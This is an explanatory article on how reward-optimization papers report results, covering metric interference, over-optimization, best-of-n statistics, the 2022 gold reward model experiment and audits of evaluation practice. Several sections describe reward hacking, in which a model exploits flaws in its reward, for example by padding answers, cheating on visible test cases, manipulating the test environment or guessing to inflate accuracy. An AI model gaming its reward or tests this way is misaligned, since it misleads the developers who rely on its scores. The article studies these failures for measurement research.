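# How papers on reward-optimized AI models report results, and when the reports overstate progress

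## What a reward-optimization paper measures and what it claims

In reward optimization, researchers choose a numerical score for an AI model's outputs, called a reward, and train the model to produce outputs that score higher. This usually happens late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. After this stage, it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows one such model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to treaty amendments and facts about the calendar. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to improve chosen behaviour. Part of it teaches the model to imitate good example answers, and much of the rest uses rewards. Developers of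 image generators and translation systems use rewards similarly.

In each round of reward-based training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward gives each answer a score. A training algorithm, called the optimizer, then slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The average reward rises over many rounds. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and returns only the one with the highest score, without changing the parameters. The optimized reward is the score that either method increases.

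### Where the reward comes from

What people want from an answer rarely fits into a formula, so researchers work with a stand-in. For open-ended tasks such as chat, the usual stand-in is a reward model, a model that researchers train to predict human preference. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give each answer a single number. If two answers get the scores r_A and r_B, the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) puts the chance that a person prefers A at

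1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Human labels are expensive, and many developers replace the people with an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs. The reward then inherits the judge's blind spots, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out.

Other rewards were originally automatic metrics for comparing finished systems. Translation researchers have long scored their systems with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, and with neural metrics such as COMET. They now also use such metrics to build the systems, for instance to filter training data or choose among candidate translations.

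Models trained on mathematics and code often receive a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by an automatic check. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of unit tests for programs and exact matches for numerical answers. Such checks don't require guessing what people prefer, but they are narrow. Exact matching gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same reward if they end in the same number.

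### The usual paper

A typical paper uses a new method to train an existing model on a reward, then compares the result in a table with baselines, which are the starting model or rival methods. Each score depends partly on luck because training and testing both involve random choices, such as the order of the prompts or which of several likely words the model picks. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same method yields a slightly different model and score with another seed.

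Many authors also give the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To estimate it, they sample answers y from the trained model and average the difference

log p_trained(y) − log p_start(y).

The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If every answer that the trained model produces is twice as likely as it was at the start, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. During training, researchers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

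When a paper is about an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, two more terms matter. The harness is the software that runs the model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and controls what the model can access. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did during a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a booking agent to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with the agent announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A grader that checks only the announcement can't verify that the reservation exists.

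### An invented results table

The numbers below are made up. Suppose a team trains a chat assistant against a reward model, once with an established optimizer and once with a new one. The team tests the model trained with the new optimizer halfway through training and at the end, and shifts both automatic scores so that the starting model gets 0.

| Model | Optimized reward | Related metric | Human preference over the starting model | KL divergence |
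|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0 |
| Established optimizer, end | 1.4 | 0.6 | 55% | 12 |
| New optimizer, halfway | 1.6 | 0.7 | 58% | 10 |
| New optimizer, end | 2.9 | 0.9 | 43% | 30 |

The related metric is a second reward model, which another group built from much of the same preference data and the team never trained against. The human column gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the row's answer over the starting model's, so 50% means no difference. Some real papers present their evidence in a similar way. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), on image generation, separates the training reward from evaluators used only at test time and adds human judgments.

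The final model scores twice as high on the reward it was trained to maximize as the model trained with the established optimizer. It also leads on the related metric, but by a smaller margin. However, people prefer the starting model's answers to the final model's.

If the team published only the two automatic scores, its evaluation would suffer from metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for the use of the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. A related metric can seem independent because the system was not tuned on it. But it shares data, design or errors with the tuning metric, so some of the outputs that one overrates will be overrated by the other. Interference is a fault in the evaluation, so it would be present even if the human column had risen to 70%, though the team would have had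 no good way of knowing about that rise from the automatic scores. The remedy is an independent measure that played no part in training, selection or tuning and does not share the reward's errors.

Over-optimization means training past the point where a higher reward brings better answers. In the first half of training, human preference rose with the reward, from 50% to 58%. In the second half, the reward kept rising while preference fell by fifteen points. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. The over-optimized model may earn its reward of 2.9 even on prompts it has never seen, because it has become better at earning a reward that no longer tracks the quality of its answers.

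In reward hacking, the model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in it, without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The table can only give grounds for suspicion. To confirm hacking, someone has to read the answers and find, say, that they have doubled in length and that the reward model scores longer answers higher whether or not the extra text helps. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey, lists several forms of hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting whatever the score leaves out. Hacking need not lower an average either, since a coding model could cheat on one task in twenty and improve on the rest without cheating.

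Theorists define reward hacking more strictly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, but it left open what counts as poor. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets the threshold at the starting model's performance and also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Without that second condition, the definition would include cases where a team deliberately rewarded bad answers and got them. The last row of the table meets this definition, since 43% is below 50%. If preference had ended at 53%, the model would still be over-optimized, because it was better halfway through, but it would not be a case of hacking in the strict sense. The looser sense is more useful for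 reading a results table, since a model can exploit its reward and still end up somewhat better than it began.

### Why a reported gain can be too large

Besides reward hacking, an under-measured baseline can make a reported gain larger than the real one. Suppose the starting model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt. With eight independent attempts at each problem and credit for any success, it will solve 1 − 0.8⁸ of them, or 83%. Comparing a trained model's score on eight attempts with the starting model's score on one could therefore show a rise from 20% to 83% with no improvement at all. Tu and colleagues call this a budget mismatch. Answer formatting can also lower the baseline. If the harness looks for the final number after a set phrase and the starting model puts it in a box, correct answers count as wrong, and training that teaches only the phrase will look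 like a large improvement in mathematics. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts and equally careful prompts, and puts as much effort into tuning rival methods as the new one.

Chance can also produce a gain. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 30-question test, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), about nine percentage points, so two runs of the same model will often differ by ten points or more. Running a method five times and reporting only the best result makes the problem worse. To check for chance gains, researchers can repeat both training and testing with several seeds and report the spread. Repeated tests of one trained model measure only the noise in testing, not the variation between training runs.

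Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can also make a score misleading. A model that has seen the answers can recall them, so its score no longer shows how it would do on new problems. The test material may have been in the main training data of a starting model that somebody else built, and post-training may then make the model better at recalling what it memorized. When researchers have access to both the training and test data, they look for matching runs of words. Otherwise, they write new questions, or reword old ones and check whether the score drops.

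None of these checks can replace another. If a model exploits its reward, training it with ten seeds will still show a large gain with a small spread. Fresh prompts expose memorized answers but not a reward model's bias toward long answers, because the same reward model also grades the answers to the fresh prompts. An independent measure doesn't correct an unfair comparison in which the starting model had one attempt and the trained model had eight. Detecting a gamed reward requires both an independent measure and a reading of the outputs.

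Some cases fall between these causes. Tu and colleagues describe attempt inflation, in which a model that used to decline questions starts to guess. Accuracy goes up if the benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, even though the model may have learned nothing new. This is close to hacking when the training reward favored guessing in the same way, although the model may not have broken any rule.

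### A better optimizer or a better model

Reward-optimization papers make two sorts of claim, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. One is that an optimizer raises a given reward faster or further than rival optimizers do. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with an established one by plotting the reward of each during training. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence, on the reasoning that a high reward counts for less if the model had to move unreasonably far from its starting point to get it.

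The optimized reward is the right thing to measure for a claim of this sort, and it can be enough. The reward's flaws hardly matter, just as a race over a wrongly measured course still shows who ran faster. In the invented table, the new optimizer reached a reward of 1.6 at a divergence of 10, while the established one reached only 1.4 at a divergence of 12. With equal tuning and enough seeds, that would be fair evidence that the new optimizer is more effective. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns against using divergence to compare the amount of optimization across different methods, because a model can drift far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

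Other papers claim that their model is better, for example that it is more helpful, reasons better, or is closer to what people want. The optimized reward alone cannot support this claim. Every row of the invented table is consistent with the optimizer claim, but the last row contradicts the model claim. Computing the same reward on held-out prompts doesn't solve the problem, because it guards against memorized prompts but doesn't correct errors in the reward.

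The gap between what a paper measures and what it claims depends on the reward and on the wording of the claim. If a verifiable reward checks final answers, and the paper claims only that its model gets more final answers right, a score on new problems of the same kind is very close to a direct measure of that claim. The score is weaker evidence that the model reasons better, because the check never covered the reasoning. With a reward model, the gap is larger from the start because the reward is itself a prediction of someone's preference.

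Human judgment is the obvious way to close the gap, but it isn't always independent of the reward model. Lambert notes that people who rate answers quickly can mistake length for thoroughness. If the team's raters had skimmed like the labelers whose ratings trained its reward model, the human column would have shared the reward model's error, and its last row might have been 65%.

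## Why a score loses meaning once it is optimized

A reward that measures the quality of a model's answers fairly well can stop doing so once someone optimizes it, even if the reward itself doesn't change. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Picking the answers with the highest scores is enough to cause this when the scores are noisy, even if the model doesn't cheat.

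### Picking the best of sixteen

In a simple example, a team picks the answer with the highest reward out of 16. The reward equals Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality and E is the reward's error. Q and E are independent, and each is standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77 (the integral of x · 16 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁵, where φ is the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of x). The reward is the sum of two independent parts, Q and E, each with variance 1, so it has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or 1.41. The winning answer's reward therefore averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Q and E contribute equally to this on average, so true quality, Q, rises by only 1.25.

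Gao and colleagues give a general rule for normal errors. If Q is true quality and E is the error in the score, the real share of the gain is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). Any error therefore inflates the gain, and a larger error inflates it more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

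Suppose the team checks the winning answer with a second metric, Q + E′, whose error has the same spread as E and a correlation of 0.5 with it. The winner's E averages 1.25, so its E′ averages half of that, or 0.62. The second metric then shows a gain of 1.25 + 0.62 = 1.87, which is 50% larger than the real gain. With a correlation of 0 it would show the true 1.25, and with a correlation of 1 it would show the full 2.50. This is a simple example of metric interference, which Pombal and colleagues measured in translation.

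### How quality can fall

More sampling always improves quality in this example, but only half as much as the reward indicates. Quality drops only if the reward's errors are especially bad among its highest scores. Lambert mentions that this can have a mundane cause, such as quirks in a reward model's training that lead it to give high scores to repeated rare tokens (words or word fragments).

Now suppose 1% of the model's answers are exploits of that kind, with a higher reward than any ordinary answer and a quality of −2. The other 99% are unchanged. The chance that n samples include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and whenever they do, an exploit is selected.

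| Answers sampled | Chance of at least one exploit | Average quality if no exploits existed | Average quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.66 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.00 | −1.69 |

The reward keeps rising as the number of samples grows, but average quality peaks at about a dozen. At 64 samples, choosing the answer with the highest reward gives slightly worse results than choosing one at random.

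A reward can do well in tests before optimization and still fail once a model is optimized against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's ordinary output, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, so the reward would look excellent. But an optimizer that maximizes only the reward will always produce the third answer, and average quality will drop from 0.74 to 0.4.

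*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of a reward's scores can change the average quality of a best-of-n answer by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of quality. A flaw in the top 1% therefore has little effect with two samples, but with 64, about half of the selected answers come from that top 1%.

When the highest-scoring answer is picked from a set of samples, the effect of drawing more samples depends on the errors in the score. Assume that quality has an upper limit and that the error is independent of it. With normal errors, more samples keep pushing quality towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge values are more common still, the highest score eventually almost always reflects a huge error, and quality returns to that of a random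 answer. Quality can end up below random only if the error depends on quality. If the reward scores bad answers more erratically than good ones, bad answers get most of the extreme scores, and quality falls below random even with normal errors.

### The gold reward model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and later fell, while the optimized reward kept rising.

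The team described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β the later decline, and both depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with 60,000.

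Best-of-n has a convenient formula for KL divergence. If no two answers tie, selection makes an answer at rank u (0 for the lowest reward, 1 for the highest) n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n,

or 1.84 for 16 samples and 4.55 for 256. The divergence thus grows roughly like log n, and the largest of n normal draws grows roughly like √(2 log n). This is why gains from selection look nearly straight when someone plots them against √KL.

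Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Noise alone can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors the gold score would keep rising. They say the main limit of their design is that it leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

### What later work changed

Many papers treated the best-of-n divergence formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model gives two answers equally often, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because any particular text is very unlikely, but it can be far off for yes-or-no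 answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took the curve originally found for reinforcement learning and applied it to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve also fitted these methods well, and correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

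Khalaf and colleagues list three patterns besides a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline that later reverses. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in 13 real reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on the same code benchmark. One reward model did best at two samples and had lost 5.9 points of accuracy by 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second sample on, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. These results don't rule out declines beyond 32 samples, and the exploit table above shows how a flaw can stay hidden at small n.

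Iterated training was the most promising remedy in 2022. Developers collect new labels on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k such rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, if α and β stayed constant and the distances added up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimization shrank but didn't disappear, and the gains flattened after three rounds. With a single round, the gold score dropped below zero past a KL divergence of about 200, but it stayed positive after four rounds. The best method pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted from the original model each time. Continuing from the previous round's model, as the 2022 calculation assumes,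 did worse because a model that had already over-optimized was hard to correct.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much the amount of preference data limits the gain from optimization. In their model, where quality is normally distributed, the gain can't exceed a multiple of √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score closely followed √log M, which grows by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. They selected and reweighted sampled answers, so the results don't show how a model under training would behave.

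### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the model where the reward is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this idea from a simulation with a gold model. The reward model picked the better answer in 75.91% of pairs that resembled its training data but only 58.10% of pairs that didn't, where guessing would get 50%. Answers unlike the training data became more common as training went on. But the penalty measures distance from the starting model, while the reward's reliability depends on distance from the reward model's training data. The penalty therefore also discourages changes that the reward model could have scored accurately.

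In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, it raised the optimized reward but left the gold score unchanged. A plot of reward against KL divergence, which some papers offer as evidence of efficient optimization, could therefore improve with no gain in quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the worst case. If one answer in a million gets a reward 1,000 points too high, and training makes it appear once in a thousand answers, the average reward rises by about one point at a KL divergence of only 0.006 from the original model. By comparison, picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19. The paper proves that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the divergence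 shrinks to zero and quality stays at its starting level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a KL penalty is enough for good results.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. For one model, the researchers searched for token strings with very high rewards. Producing the best string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13. This makes the worst case unlikely for that model, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

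Even a small KL divergence does little to limit how much the reward's average error can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that if the reward's errors lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2). At a divergence of 2, this bound equals M, which is already the most the average could change within that range. Best-of-16 sampling comes close to this point, with a divergence of 1.84.

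*Better Call Reward* (2026), on a legal reasoning model, seems to report harm at much smaller divergences. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence never exceeded 0.0073. That figure is suspicious because, under the same inequality, it would allow accuracy to differ by only about 8 points between those two steps. With so few questions, chance may explain some of the larger drop. It is more likely that the software logged an average per token and that the divergence over whole answers was much larger. The harm itself is clear, since accuracy on a pool of 320 examples was 43 points lower after training, while the answers had more citations and legal jargon.

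*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of best-of-n that draws one candidate at random, with better odds for higher rewards. This softer selection also reduces over-optimization, especially when the reward is of poor quality.

### Comparing two methods

If quality rises and then falls during optimization, the ranking of two methods can depend on when someone compares them. On the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, numbers chosen for convenience, quality peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to 0 at d = 4. Suppose two optimizers follow this curve, one twice as fast as the other. When the slow one is at d = 1 and the fast one at d = 2, their qualities are 0.75 and 1, so the fast one looks better. Later, at d = 2 and d = 4, their qualities are 1 and 0, and the ranking reverses. Neither optimizer is better at producing quality, since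 both reach the same peak, but the fast one has the higher reward at both steps.

Comparing the methods at the same reward accounts for differences in speed, but it assumes that a given increase in reward improves quality equally under each method. That assumption failed in the 2022 experiment, where best-of-n had the higher gold score at low rewards but reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

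Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible answers, so every number is exact. The best answer has a quality of 0.9, and the average quality before optimization is 0.31. Two rare answers, together 4% of the output, have low quality but the highest rewards. Wahi optimizes this reward in three ways: best-of-n, a flexible reweighting of all five answers (a stand-in for training), and a limited adjustment with a single parameter (a stand-in for editing the prompt). The table gives the resulting quality; the 0.61 follows from Wahi's published numbers.

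| Method | Highest quality along the way | Quality at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Flexible reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Limited adjustment | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The order reverses completely between the two columns. The last column uses an arbitrary stopping point for each method, but the training step at which a paper stops is also arbitrary. Methods with the same reward can also differ in quality. At a reward of 0.79, the limited adjustment ends with a quality of 0.60, while best-of-9 has a quality of 0.68.

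Limited methods are not always safe. Wahi's second reward gives too high a score to the most common answer, which is worthless. With this reward, best-of-n and flexible reweighting make the output worse from the start, and the limited adjustment lowers quality to 0.04 while raising the reward to 0.87.

A reward-only comparison is still legitimate for a claim about the optimizer alone. It can also support a claim about quality if the reward ranks answers correctly. As Wahi points out, if the reward differs from quality only by a constant, optimizing it can't systematically reduce quality. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so distortions that preserve the order don't affect it. Training on the average reward is more sensitive to distortion. If the reward exaggerates differences at the top of the scale, a model that gives a few brilliant answers and many bad ones can score higher than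 one that is consistently good.

Even the noisy reward from the best-of-16 example ranks best-of-n procedures correctly. A procedure with a higher average reward also has higher average quality, although the difference in reward is twice the difference in quality. The ranking is correct because error makes up the same share of every procedure's reward. When two methods change a model in different ways, the reward doesn't show whether error makes up the same share for both.

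## How often papers rely on the reward they optimized: counts of the literature

Nobody appears to have counted how many post-training papers compare methods only on the reward they optimized, so any percentage for this practice is a guess. The nearest published counts cover which metrics translation papers report, how often papers have people judge generated text, who gives the feedback in robotics experiments, and how many papers repeat their training runs.

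### Translation papers with a single metric

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) covers the longest period of these counts, with 769 annotated papers from 2010 to 2020. The papers came from the main computational linguistics conferences, had "MT" or "translation" in their titles, and compared at least two systems. The annotations record which automatic metrics each paper used and whether it included human judgments of overall translation quality, tested differences for statistical significance, or copied rival scores from earlier work. A paper got credit if even one of its comparisons qualified, so if anything the count makes the field's evaluations look more rigorous than they were.

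Nearly all the papers (98.8%) reported BLEU, and 74.3% reported it with no second metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. Over the decade, researchers proposed 108 new metrics that agreed better with human judgment than BLEU did, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences, except in the papers that introduced them.

Researchers who rely on BLEU alone can pick the wrong winner. In a 2020 Japanese-to-English translation contest, one system led by 1.1 BLEU points, a margin that most papers would treat as strong evidence. But human judges ranked a rival first, and the rival also scored slightly higher on chrF, a metric that compares character sequences.

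Copying scores from other papers also creates an unfair baseline. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own scores with copied ones. When Marie and colleagues scored one system's output using several common ways of handling capitals, punctuation and word boundaries, its BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8. Two teams that prepared their text differently could therefore report scores two points apart for identical translations.

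Significance tests check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. The share of papers that included one peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Many researchers instead judged significance by the size of the difference, which doesn't work. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

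These counts don't show how often translation papers relied on a metric they had optimized, because the annotators recorded which metrics a paper reported but not which ones had shaped the system. Text generators of that period usually learned to imitate reference texts. But Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that from about 2016, some researchers trained translation systems directly on word-overlap metrics, and that these rewards produced clumsy text with high scores. BLEU could also affect a system less directly. In Marie and colleagues' own experiments, the training software measured BLEU on validation data and kept the version with the best score, which is a mild form of metric interference. The 74.3% therefore includes, in unknown proportions, papers that trained on BLEU, papers that used it to choose a version, and papers that only measured it at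 the end.

### How often people judge generated text

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, started from 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at much the same conferences. After a keyword search, three language models voted on whether each paper studied long-form generation (dialogue and summarization, for example, but not translation or code) and whether people had evaluated the outputs. Adding up their counts for each conference gives these yearly totals:

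| Year | Long-form generation papers | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers with human evaluation almost doubled in two years, while the number of long-form papers nearly tripled.

The language models misclassified some papers. Annotators found that 72 of 356 papers that passed both filters should have failed at least one, while 3 of 50 papers the models rejected for lack of human evaluation did include it. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the 2025 share at roughly 40%. The same correction would also lower the shares for earlier years, so the decline remains.

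A paper that reports only its optimized reward has no human evaluation, so such papers made up at most about 60% of the long-form literature in 2025. The true share is probably far lower, since a paper without human judges may still use an outside benchmark or a metric it never optimized. Most papers in that literature may not have optimized a reward at all, and among those that did, the proportion without human evaluation could be higher or lower than 60%.

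A human evaluation can be too small or too poorly reported to support a conclusion. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full and checked them for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the evaluation. The median paper gave seven. Fifteen percent of papers omitted the number of judged samples, and 23% omitted the number of judges. Among papers that gave these numbers, the medians were 170 samples and three judges. Only 9% of papers reported any statistical measure of uncertainty, and none calculated in advance how many samples it needed. Of the papers that described their judges, 13% used their own authors as judges.

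If 170 samples mean 170 independent comparisons between two models, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so a model that people prefer 55% of the time would often be indistinguishable from one that is no better than its rival.

About half of the 284 papers also used LLM judges, and a fifth of those used them to rate at least one quality that no person had checked. More papers now use human evaluation to test whether an LLM judge is reliable. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among these papers, even though a mistake in the human ratings carries over to every score the judge gives.

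### Simulated teachers in robotics

In robotics, *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) counts human involvement in 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. In preference learning, an agent learns its reward from comparisons between clips of its behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor found the studies by searching and by following citations to well-known papers, and they excluded work on language models, purely theoretical papers, and papers that existed only as preprints.

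They report that fewer than half of the studies tested their algorithm with people other than the authors. They list 22 that did and 23 that didn't. One 2023 paper seems to be in both groups, which would make the true figure 21 or 22 out of 44, so "about half" is a fairer summary. Eighteen of the listed studies give a number of participants, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Only 41% of the studies with outside participants included anyone who wasn't an expert.

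Unlike the judges in the long-form count, these participants supplied the preferences from which the agent learned its reward. Studies without them used a simulated teacher, a program that picks whichever clip scores higher on a known, correct reward. Such a study can still end with a sound test. In Muslimani and Taylor's own simulated experiments, the agents trained on a learned reward, but the researchers scored them on the correct one or on the share of tasks completed. A simulated robot has an exact, independent measure of success, which a chat assistant lacks. The half of the studies without outside participants may therefore not have relied on the reward they optimized.

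Their weakness is that real people are less consistent than the program. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, had eight people rate clips of simulated robots. They used from 4 to 12 rating levels and frequently gave different ratings to clips that had about the same score under the correct reward. Agents trained on these ratings still did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings. In the 2024 experiments, the new method also did about equally well with human and simulated teachers on one of two balancing tasks. These are small studies of simple tasks, but in them, using simulated teachers instead of people would not have inflated the results by much.

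### Repeated runs and undisclosed settings

One small audit covers *post-training* papers. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which surveys methods for working out which steps of a long answer deserve credit for its reward, checked the full text of 42 core papers against a list of details. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents and related settings reported repeated training runs. The other 32 gave readers no direct way to separate a method's effect from luck in training. The survey says that the difference between the two groups may reflect computing costs and the maturity of the tasks, and it doesn't treat the difference as evidence that one group's methods are better.

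An earlier version of the survey also compiled the gains that papers reported. A later version dropped them because starting models, data and evaluation settings differed too much for a fair comparison. The survey's audit is useful evidence about chance and baselines, but it didn't record whether the reported score was also the reward.

Benchmark papers also omit details of their evaluations. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve papers on how fully they described their evaluations. The average was 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the twelve fully specified its harness, mainly because the software environments they pointed to can change while keeping the same label. A later team may therefore unknowingly run a rival method under different conditions. The paper was a pilot and recommends a larger audit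 with several raters.

### Two fields that seldom cite each other

Reward researchers might overlook the dangers of optimizing a metric because they rarely read research on metrics. Gehrmann measured how often the two fields cite each other, using up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and about 10,000 citations per field and year. A citation counted as crossing between fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained a word typical of the other field, such as "metric" or "reward", and fewer than 10% of citations met this criterion. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards.

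The method is crude. It counted "policy" as a word typical of reward research, and the abstract of a paper about evaluation can easily lack the word "metric". Citations also don't show what a paper's results tables contain, and a team that has never cited the metrics literature may still run a careful human evaluation.

Gehrmann's small experiment illustrates the harm from this separation more concretely. One benchmark tests whether reward models can pick which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. On its hard examples, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters chose correctly for 86% of translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. The benchmark's creators had concluded that hard examples required more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried an existing metric. However, the metric did worse than GPT-4o on translations from Chinese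 into English, scoring 59% to GPT-4o's 77%.

### What individual papers report

Rewards and metrics are especially hard to separate in image generation. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers have converged on a few standard reward models, such as ImageReward and PickScore, to evaluate their generators. Shared measures make papers easier to compare. But when a team trains on ImageReward and tests on PickScore, both models predict human preference and may make the same errors.

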